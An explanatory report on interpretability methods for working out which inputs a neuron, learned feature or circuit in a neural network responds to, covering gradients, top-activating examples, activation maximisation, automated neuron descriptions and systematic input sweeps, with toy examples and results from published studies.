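# How to find which inputs a neuron or circuit responds to: backpropagation and systematic input variation

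## What it means for a neuron to depend on an input

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a single number. Training sets the weights that connect the neurons, and programmers don't decide what each neuron does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, therefore often begin with one neuron and ask which input features raise or lower its number. An input feature is any property of the input that one can vary, such as a pixel, a word, or the last digit of a number.

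The approach comes from neurophysiology. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) shone slits of light in front of anaesthetised cats and found that turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished a cell's response. Plotting a cell's firing against the angle of the slit gives a tuning curve, and you can make the same plot for an artificial neuron and any input feature that varies along a scale.

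A neuron's role in a network has two parts, which *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes with terms from neuroscience. The receptive field is a unit's sensitivity to the input, and the projective field is its effect on the output. A neuron can track a property reliably without affecting the network's answer. Finding which inputs a neuron responds to means studying its receptive field.

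### One number from the whole input

A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. A fixed nonlinear function turns it into the activation, the number the neuron passes on. ReLU, the simplest common choice, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A neuron in a deep layer receives nothing directly from the input, but everything it does receive depends on the input, so its activation is still a function of the whole input. Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The first layer has two neurons:

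h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, with pre-activation z and activation a:

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

a = ReLU(z)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | z | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second-layer neuron computes "x₁ or x₂", but you can't tell this from its own weights, which are 1 and −1. You have to work through the layer below, or try different inputs and see what the neuron does. With two inputs, either takes a minute. A large model has far too many layers to work through by hand, which is why methods exist for finding what a neuron depends on.

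### Neurons in a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector per token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in:

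stream after layer i = stream before layer i + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern. It then adds to the residual stream a sum of vectors from those positions, weighted by the pattern. The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. So a neuron at the last token of "six months after August" can respond to "six" only because attention has already moved information about that word to the last position.

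Most current models use a gated neuron, which multiplies two numbers together. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU, the most widely adopted version. If x is the residual stream vector at one position (after a rescaling step), the activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, g is the neuron's gate vector and u its up vector. The neuron then adds a times a third vector, d, to the stream. The activation is the single number before that last multiplication, a convention that *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) spells out for models that handle images as well as text.

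A ReLU neuron's activation depends on one direction in its input and is either zero or positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation depends on two directions, which give its gate value and its up value, and that strong activations can have either sign. When the gate value is large, the sign of the up value determines whether the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it. A slightly negative gate value reverses that sign, because SiLU is slightly below zero there. A gated neuron's strongest activations therefore come from two sets of inputs, one producing the most positive activations and the other the most negative.

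*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats every gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the gate value is large, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly the product (g · x)(u · x), which equals a quarter of ((u + g) · x)² − ((u − g) · x)². Large positive activations therefore correspond to the direction u + g, and large negative ones to the direction u − g.

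Multiplying the gate by the up value also lets a neuron combine two facts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as what time it will be six hours after 15:00. In layer 18, the gate of neuron 8887 is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its up value is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Looking at only one of these numbers would miss the neuron's dependence on the other.

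### What to fix before asking

The question "Which inputs does neuron 8887 respond to?" is incomplete without saying which token positions to consider, because the model computes the neuron's activation separately at every token. A sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the same neuron at two positions as two different things. Feucht and colleagues look only at the last token, after checking by intervention that it is the right position. Another option is to take the largest activation over several tokens, which is sensible for a phrase but discards where the neuron fired.

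One must also choose whether to measure dependence by the pre-activation z or the activation a. In the toy network, moving from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0) raises z from −0.5 to −0.1 but leaves a at 0, so x₁ has no effect on the activation there, although it brings the neuron most of the way to its threshold. The activation is usually the quantity that matters, because only it reaches later layers, but the pre-activation shows dependence that the nonlinearity has cut off. A gated neuron has two such pre-activation numbers, the gate and up values, and Feucht and colleagues plot them separately. To use the functions in Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, part of a library for PyTorch, a researcher names a layer and an index within it, and a switch determines whether the scores explain the layer's input or its output.

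Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary models that represent a layer with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from these units, while a transcoder learns to use them to predict an MLP's output from its input. The units are called learned features. Like a neuron, each one has an activation value on every token, so the same methods apply.

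Whether learned features are a better unit than neurons is less clear than it seemed a few years ago. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verb agree with its subject, and that these circuits were about as compact as those made of learned features. This result depended on using neuron activations, which gave circuits a hundred times smaller than using the individual coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that close to half of the features active in late layers were close copies of single neurons. Learned features still had an advantage on very specific patterns. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the example that most strongly activated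 the best neuron almost never did.

A circuit, a group of connected units that together carry out one function, has no single activation, so the researcher has to choose a number to represent its output. For the verb task, Arora and colleagues use a difference between logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. After "The parents", this is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Melander and colleagues, working with image classifiers, suggest the score of the top answer, the sum of the few highest scores, or the spread of the output distribution. A word that raises the scores of "are" and "is" by the same amount changes their sum but not their difference, so the same circuit would appear to depend on that word when measured by the sum but not by the difference.

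### Presence, change and credit

"The neuron responds to x₁" can still mean three things, which differ for the toy neuron at the input (1, 1). It can mean that x₁ is present when the neuron fires, which is true here. It can mean that the activation would change if x₁ went to 0, which is false here, because x₂ is still on and keeps the activation at 0.5. Or it can mean that x₁ accounts for some share of the activation. That share is half if one compares with (0, 0), since the activation rose by 0.5 and the network treats its two inputs exactly alike.

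*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turns the question of presence into a precise test of whether the neuron fires on all inputs with the feature, and only on those. The toy neuron passes the "all" part for x₁ but fails the "only" part, because it also fires on (0, 1), where x₁ is 0. Huang and colleagues applied this test to 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using descriptions written by GPT-4 and picked from the highest-scoring 0.6%. The neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the strings that made them fire fitted the descriptions.

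Even if a label perfectly predicts when a neuron fires, the neuron may not depend on what the label describes. Suppose a neuron is sensitive only to the dollar sign. In ordinary text a digit nearly always follows a dollar sign, so someone who reads the inputs on which the neuron fires will see digits in nearly all of them and may well label it a digit neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that examples of high activation support only correlational explanations.

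Whether the activation would change is a causal question, and the direct way to answer it is to change the feature and run the network again. Deleting the dollar sign while keeping the digits reveals the mistake. But the answer applies only to the particular change made. At (1, 1), lowering x₁ to 0 doesn't change the toy neuron's activation, but lowering both inputs to 0 reduces it to zero.

Credit, or attribution, divides the activation among the input features. It needs a baseline, a reference input that counts as "nothing there", and many methods require the shares to add up to the difference between the activation on the input and the activation on the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a family of methods, these shares do not reliably show how the activation would change if a feature changed. The family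 includes integrated gradients, which adds up sensitivities along a path from the baseline to the input. Under these methods, raising a feature with positive credit may not raise the output, and a feature with zero credit may still be relevant. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who infers local behaviour from such scores alone cannot count on doing better than random guessing.

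For example, x₁ gets a credit of 0.25 in the toy neuron at (1, 1), where nudging x₁ has no effect. A neuron whose activation repeats every ten numbers has the same activation at 6 as at a baseline of 16, so the number gets zero credit, although going from 6 to 7 may change the activation a great deal. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that no method that gives each feature a single score can serve both purposes, because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and one constant, and D scores cannot hold D + 1 numbers.

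### One input or a whole domain

All three questions can concern a single input or a whole set of them. For the toy neuron, switching x₁ on adds 0.5 to the activation when x₂ is 0 and nothing when x₂ is 1. The average effect is 0.25, which is correct for the domain and wrong for every input in it. (Averages do worse still with periodic neurons, where the ups and downs can cancel out.)

How well we can support a claim about a domain depends on how much of that domain we test. Feucht and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers from 1 to 100, which left no untested inputs in that domain. A claim about a neuron's behaviour on text in general rests on a sample, because nobody can run every English sentence.

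Papers use the term "global" attribution differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "local" for attribution that measures the effect of infinitesimal changes and "global" for attribution that measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Both kinds explain one input at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues use "global" for methods that describe a whole population of inputs.

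### Backward passes and forward passes

The gradient of an activation lists, for each input number, the rate at which the activation would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes this list with the chain rule, working back from the neuron one layer at a time, multiplying by the local slopes and summing over the paths. Engineers mostly know it from training, where it computes how sensitive the error is to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the calculation runs back to the input.

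At (1, 1) in the toy network, x₁ affects the neuron through both h₁ and h₂. The path through h₁ contributes 1 × 1 and the path through h₂ contributes −1 × 1, so the entry for x₁ is 0. At (0.8, 0), h₂ is off, so only the path through h₁ contributes and the entry is 1.

A zero entry in the gradient means only that the function is flat at that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives an example in which the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 and levels off before the input, so the gradient at the input is 0. Text adds another problem, because no tiny step leads from "August" to "September". The gradient is taken with respect to the numbers in a token's vector, so one has to check whether it predicts the effect of swapping the word.

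Computing a gradient takes less computation than varying the inputs one at a time. After one forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output, a single backward pass gives the sensitivity of one activation to every input number. Varying the input requires a forward pass for every variant, so nudging a thousand input numbers one at a time takes a thousand passes, and the full addition table takes ten thousand. However, varying the input measures real changes of any size, and Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the question is concrete, evaluating the model many times can work better than more elaborate attribution methods.

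Varying the inputs can take less computation than backpropagation when there are many neurons to study. A backward pass computes the gradient of one neuron with respect to all its inputs, so each neuron needs its own pass. A forward pass computes the activations of all neurons on one input, so a single run over a body of text can record all of the roughly 14,000 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B.

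## Reading the inputs that excite the neuron most

The usual first step with an unfamiliar neuron is to run a large body of text or images through the network, record the neuron's activation at every token or image, and examine the inputs that activated it most. This requires no theory of what the neuron does, and a single run can collect this data for every neuron in the network. With text, researchers usually rank excerpts by their highest activation and mark the token where it occurred.

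*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) collected the excerpts that most strongly activate each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text. These neurons are gated and can have strong activations of either sign, so the paper keeps one list of the most positive excerpts for each neuron and another of the most negative. One neuron's positive list mentions the eastern Sierra and the east coast, while its negative list mentions Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Someone who read only the positive list would call it an "east" neuron and miss its response to the Pacific Northwest.

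In a model that processes text from left to right, only the tokens up to and including the one where the neuron fires can affect that activation, which is easy to forget when reading a whole paragraph. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses language models to describe neurons, includes this rule in the models' instructions.

### Weaker activations and silent inputs

The top of the list leaves out most of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 100 images that excited a neuron most, 0.2% of the set, accounted on average for 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. (They added up absolute changes, helpful and harmful alike, so some of that long tail may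 be noise.)

Images that activate a neuron less strongly can also show a different subject from those that activate it most. Neuron 136, in one of the network's late layers, fires most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals, so looking only at its ten most activating images would miss the dogs.

So it helps to read examples from several bands of the activation range, along with some random inputs that don't activate the neuron. These random inputs show what is common in the dataset, and they can refute a label. For example, the neuron that responds only to the dollar sign has digits in nearly all of its strongest examples. One excerpt with a phone number and no activation is enough to put the "digit" label in doubt.

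### Cutting an example down to the words that matter

Many words in a long excerpt have nothing to do with the neuron. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated the trimming of excerpts for a small six-layer transformer. The method starts from the token with the highest activation and adds the preceding tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the activation on that token reaches at least half its value in the full text. If the activation was 8 in the full excerpt, the method stops at the first context that gives at least 4.

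The method then replaces each remaining word with a padding token and works out how much of the activation disappears:

importance of a word = 1 − (activation with the word replaced) / (activation with the word in place)

A value near 1 means that the neuron's activation depends on this word, and a value near 0 means that almost any word would do. For each important word, a helper language model suggests likely substitutes, and the method keeps those that preserve at least half the activation. One neuron fires on "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. Another fires at "category: reptiles" when "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae, appears at a variable distance before it.

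Foote and colleagues built these patterns from ten of each neuron's top twenty excerpts and used them to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. The average F1 score, which combines the share of real firings predicted with the share of predicted firings that were correct, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract things and depend on more context. Even the 0.68 is generous, because the test excerpts were also among the twenty that excited the neuron most.

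Choosing one-half as the threshold means the trimmed version may leave out a word that raises the activation from 4 to 8. The trimmed words also show little about how a neuron's activation varies with a number in the prompt, though they show where the number appears.

### Building an input instead of finding one

Activation maximisation does without a dataset. It searches for the input that excites the neuron most, starting from random noise and repeatedly moving the input a small step in the direction of the gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the update as

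x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the input, f(x) the neuron's activation and η the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps per image.

In the toy network, gradient ascent from (0.4, 0.3) with a step size of 0.1 moves the input to (0.5, 0.4) and then to (0.6, 0.5), because both entries of the gradient are 1. The activation reaches its maximum of 0.5 there and the gradient drops to zero, so the search ends on an input with both features half on. A reader who saw only that input would guess that the neuron needs both features, when either alone is enough. A search from (0.2, 0.1) cannot move, because the activation is flat at zero there. Maximising the pre-activation instead avoids this problem.

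With images, changing raw pixels tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but that people can't interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi instead adjust the image's frequency components, and shift, scale or rotate the image slightly at each step. This makes the pictures look more natural, but part of what they show comes from these constraints.

With text there is no small step to take, because a prompt consists of whole tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to estimate which token swaps would raise the activation, then run the promising candidates and keep the best. Left alone, such a search drifts into gibberish, so they also reward text that a language model finds probable. The quantity to maximise is

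f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ

where t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) the activation, pᵢ the probability the model gives to the i-th token, and λ the weight on fluency. Running the search with several values of λ gives a series of prompts, from strange and highly activating to readable and weaker.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of this kind on 205 learned features and found that they still struggle to produce text that is both fluent and strongly activating. The searches can also meet their target in unintended ways. In a related task, the goal was to make "rash" the likely next word in a story about a politician's healthcare plan, and the search added shingles, fever and headache, which made the word likely in its medical sense rather than the sense of "hasty". Such shortcuts are sometimes informative, for example when they show that a learned feature fires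 on a spelling regardless of its meaning, but a person has to check each case to tell.

A more serious problem is that these inputs can misrepresent what a unit responds to in ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a donut. They added a small classifier that recognises synthetic images and switches the unit between two signals. Doing the same to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

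A normally trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, so they also looked at an unmodified image classifier, Inception-V1. For last-layer units, whose class is known, they compared how earlier layers respond to the optimised image and to real photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. An image optimised for the cat unit therefore excites it largely through different earlier activations than photographs of cats do.

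They also proved that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum reveals very little about the rest of it. For neural networks in general, it isn't even enough to tell whether the output for a new input will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. For example, if a neuron's response repeats every ten numbers, the search might return 6 without showing that 16 and 26 excite the neuron just as much. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised inputs only for exploration, together with real examples from a dataset.

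### One neuron, several datasets

Real examples can also mislead, because the pattern they show can depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most excited neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from each dataset shared a convincing pattern, but the pattern differed between datasets. Questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and sentences from novels had characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

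To see how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the unmodified model. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the 768-number vector BERT computes to represent a sentence, not the MLP neurons in most of this report's examples. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
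|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The middle row is more worrying because random directions, which the network presumably had not learned to use, gave clear patterns as often as neurons did. A pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a meaningful role in the network.

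Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's representation space, and partly to the way similar sentences cluster in that space. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a cluster of similar sentences. Annotators also varied considerably in how readily they saw patterns.

The illusion was not total, because some neurons do track the same thing in all four collections. The team sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is still well above chance, which would produce 1.7% in one collection and far less in all four.

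The experiment covered only a few dozen directions in one model that is now old, but its advice to test a label on several datasets still holds and is easy to follow. Choi and colleagues, for example, combined chat with web text to bring out a wider range of behaviour. Researchers also now expect neurons to be polysemantic. *NeuronScope* has one language model describe a neuron and another split the description into separate conditions, any of which may activate the neuron.

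### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4. The model sees excerpts along with the neuron's activations and writes a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then gets the description and some text without activations, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

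r = mean[(a − mean a)(s − mean s)] / (σₐ σₛ)

where σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and a score of 0 means that the description is no help. OpenAI, where the team worked, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. These are the descriptions that Huang and colleagues later found unreliable even among the highest scorers.

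Choi and colleagues improved the procedure mostly by generating more candidates. They give their explainer model 10 to 20 excerpts with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, have it generate 25 descriptions, and keep the one with the best score. One neuron's top excerpts included a shareholder notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about datasets, a bug report and an Italian sentence on black holes. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions for this neuron. Two were vague descriptions involving technical terms and scored near zero, and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best description, with a score of 0.86, was that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB".

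On 100 neurons, their descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description while watching its score. With a different simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The ranking stayed the same, but scores from different simulators are not comparable. Describing a neuron cost about five cents. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

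The weakness of this score is the text it is computed on. Choi and colleagues use 20 of the neuron's strongest excerpts and 5 random ones, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't represent the neuron's behaviour at lower activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that showing human raters only the top inputs measures only recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. If a neuron fires only on dogs, the description "animals" gets a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on other animals.

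They compute the correlation over all inputs instead. Paying people to label every image would cost about $600 for a single description, so they show raters mainly the images likely to affect the result and correct for the uneven sampling. This and a better way of combining the ratings cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions in their comparison were weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, a method two of the researchers had invented. The comparison covers only image models, and the later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), adds that it mostly covers their late layers.

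*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe learned features, also checks descriptions against a feature's effect on the output (its projective field). A judge model reads a description and three sets of generated text, one produced while amplifying the described feature and two while amplifying random features, and has to pick the set that came from the described feature. This test is useful, but a description could pass it and still be wrong about which inputs activate the feature.

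Sometimes the relevant property isn't visible in the excerpts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports reproducing, in open models, a study of line-length counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and labelled every token with the number of characters since the last line break. Gemma 2 models predicted a break in the right place 71% to 78% of the time, and GPT-2 models did so at most 20% of the time.

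T-Tech then averaged each learned feature's activation at every position in the line and ranked the features by how much that average varied. Many respond only within a narrow stretch of the line. One in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma 2 9B near character 69. Their automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed this role, though T-Tech gives no count. The likely reason is that a reader, human or model, would have to count characters back to the last line break to see what the excerpts have in common, and nothing in the words suggests doing so. T-Tech found these features because it already suspected that position mattered and plotted activation against it.

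### From a list to a hypothesis

Reading the inputs that excite a neuron most gives a guess about which variables to vary. For example, neuron 8887 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to the combination of a starting hour that is a multiple of five and an added number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Its strongest prompts should include "six hours after 15:00" and "eleven hours after 5:00". A reader could reasonably conclude from such a list that both numbers matter and are worth changing one at a time.

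We can't tell from the list what the neuron does with them. The answers to those prompts are 21:00 and 16:00, which also leave a remainder of 1, so a neuron that responds only to the answer could produce the same examples. "Four hours after 17:00" would distinguish the two explanations, because the answer is again 21:00 but neither number in the prompt fits neuron 8887. The neuron should hardly fire on that prompt, so it won't appear among the strongest examples and has to be written by hand.

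## Varying the inputs while watching one neuron

A prompt such as "four hours after 17:00" tests one rival explanation of neuron 8887, but systematic variation can test many at once. Suppose a researcher runs a prompt for each of the 576 combinations of the 24 starting hours and the numbers 1 to 24, and records the neuron's activation on each. If the neuron needs its particular combination of starting hour and added number, it should fire strongly on 25 prompts. If it responds only to the answer's remainder, it should fire on 120.

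The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the work goes in this order:

1. Pick the neuron, the token position and the number to record. For a gated neuron this can be the activation, the gate value or the up value.
2. Pick one or more variables and list the values each will take.
3. Write a template, such as "a + b =", and keep everything in it constant except the variables.
4. Run every combination and record the result.
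5. Plot the recorded number against the variables. One variable gives a tuning curve and two give an activation grid, usually drawn as a heatmap.

The number of runs depends on the design:

| Design | Runs |
|---|---|
| Two prompts that differ in one property | 2 |
| Hiding each word of a 20-word prompt in turn | 20 |
| One variable with 100 values | 100 |
| Two variables with 100 values each, swept separately | 200 |
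| Two variables with 100 values each, in every combination | 10,000 |
| Three variables with 100 values each, in every combination | 1,000,000 |
| Hiding every possible subset of 20 words | 1,048,576 |

Running ten thousand short prompts takes little compute, but adding a third variable with a hundred values raises the count to a million, which is a lot for one question. It makes sense to choose a few values of the third variable instead and draw one grid for each.

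### One variable at a time

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, passed the numbers 0 to 300 through Llama 3 8B and recorded neurons in its first MLP layer. Neuron 6206 fires for numbers near 17 and near 170, neuron 7101 for numbers above 100, and neuron 8969 for numbers that end in 8. They could input each number by itself because these neurons depend only on the number's token. No important attention head in the model moves information between the numbers in a prompt before the first MLP layer, and position information enters only through attention.

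The classic case from vision is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, and neuron 3b:379 in most detail. Many of the images that excite this neuron most contain clocks, so someone looking at a list of top examples could easily label it "clock". The team suspected that it responds to curves at a particular orientation. Photographs contain plenty of curves, but the curves aren't labeled by orientation or radius.

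They first rotated natural images and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Each neuron's tuning curve has a single bump around one angle, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. Together the ten cover most of the circle, and neurons that respond to curves at two orientations help fill the gaps.

They then drew curves from scratch, varying orientation and curvature together, and plotted the activation as a heatmap. The drawings excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. The active region of the heatmap is roughly a triangle, because tight curves excite the neuron over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones. A tight arc contains more orientations (a full circle contains all of them), so it is more likely to include the one the neuron responds to.

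The neuron also responds weakly to straight edges in the right orientation, so it might have responded to any shape oriented that way. To check, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a point, and varied them in the same way. The active region shrank to two thin lines, one for each side of the angle. Activation was strongest where these lines touched, which is where the angle most resembled a curve. As the team rounded the angles step by step, activation rose and the triangle between the two lines filled in. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

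*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same method to neurons that fire where a finely patterned area meets a coarsely patterned one. These neurons often fire at the edges of objects, but they also fire where the pattern changes without an object boundary, so the label "boundary detector" would be misleading.

Text has variables of this kind too. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which T-Tech later reproduced in open models. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose, put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, and averaged each learned feature's activation at every position in the line. The surrounding words vary freely here, and the average is meant to cancel out their influence.

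The activations of ten features varied smoothly and strongly with position. One fires roughly from character 35 to 55 and another from 45 to 65, and usually two are active at any given position. Features that fire later in the line have wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Before the sweep, they had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not tell how these differed by reading the activating examples.

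### Pairs that differ in one property

Some properties can't be varied along a scale, but a matched pair of prompts may be enough to test them. Gurnee and colleagues use two passages with lines of up to 50 characters that differ only in an atomic number, 13 or 50. Both stop at "also called", 42 characters into the line. The next word in the first passage, "aluminum", doesn't fit on the line, but the next word in the second, "tin", does. Both atomic numbers have two digits, so the passages stop at the same position in the line, and a feature that fires on only one of them can't be responding to position alone. It could still be responding to aluminum as a topic, so one pair isn't enough to conclude that the feature tracks whether the word fits.

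The choice of comparison also matters. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026) tested whether a language model called Ouro holds the intermediate sum a + b while it works out a + b − c. The researchers compared how well different expressions could be read from the model's internal state, using a measure they knew might favour differences over sums. Comparing a + b with a − b was therefore a demanding test, and a + b came out ahead on all 24 prompt templates. Comparing a − c with a + c could not separate the hypothesis from the bias, because both predict that a − c wins. When the researchers ranked a + b against all 30 other combinations, it came first in one study and second in the other, which weakens the claim under a rule they had set beforehand.

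### Hiding parts of the input

Masking is useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which variable to sweep. In the simplest version, the researcher hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the activation falls. Foote and colleagues did this by replacing words with a padding token. With images, the researcher can slide a patch across the picture or cover random areas.

Hiding parts one at a time misses cases where either of two parts is enough, as in the toy network at (1, 1). Hiding everything except x₁ there leaves the activation at 0.5, so x₁ is sufficient, but it isn't necessary because x₂ is also enough. It helps to test each part both by hiding it and by hiding everything else.

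Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest region of an image that keeps the activation high. For each allowed area a, they find the best mask:

mₐ = the mask m of area a that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x)

Here x is the image, Φ is the activation, and m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The method then selects the smallest area for which Φ(mₐ ⊗ x) reaches a chosen threshold, such as the activation on the full image. The main examples use an image classifier's score for the correct class, but the method also works on activations inside the network. For one picture of a porcupine, the score was higher with all but the best 15% of the image blurred than with the whole image visible. Blurring only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

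The search adjusts the mask using gradients. With six mask areas and 1,600 steps for each, it needs about 9,600 forward and backward passes per image, nearly as many as the number of prompts in a full addition grid. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden part, because the neuron may respond to the replacement itself, such as a black rectangle or a row of padding tokens. Fong and colleagues blur the hidden part and allow only smooth masks, since an unrestricted search tends to find strange patterns that disrupt the network in ways ordinary images don't.

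### Every combination of two variables

Arithmetic makes it easy to test every combination of numbers in a range, because two numbers and an operator specify the whole prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with both numbers from 0 to 300, a total of 90,601 pairs for each of the four operators, and recorded MLP neuron activations at the equals sign. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, regardless of which two numbers produce it.

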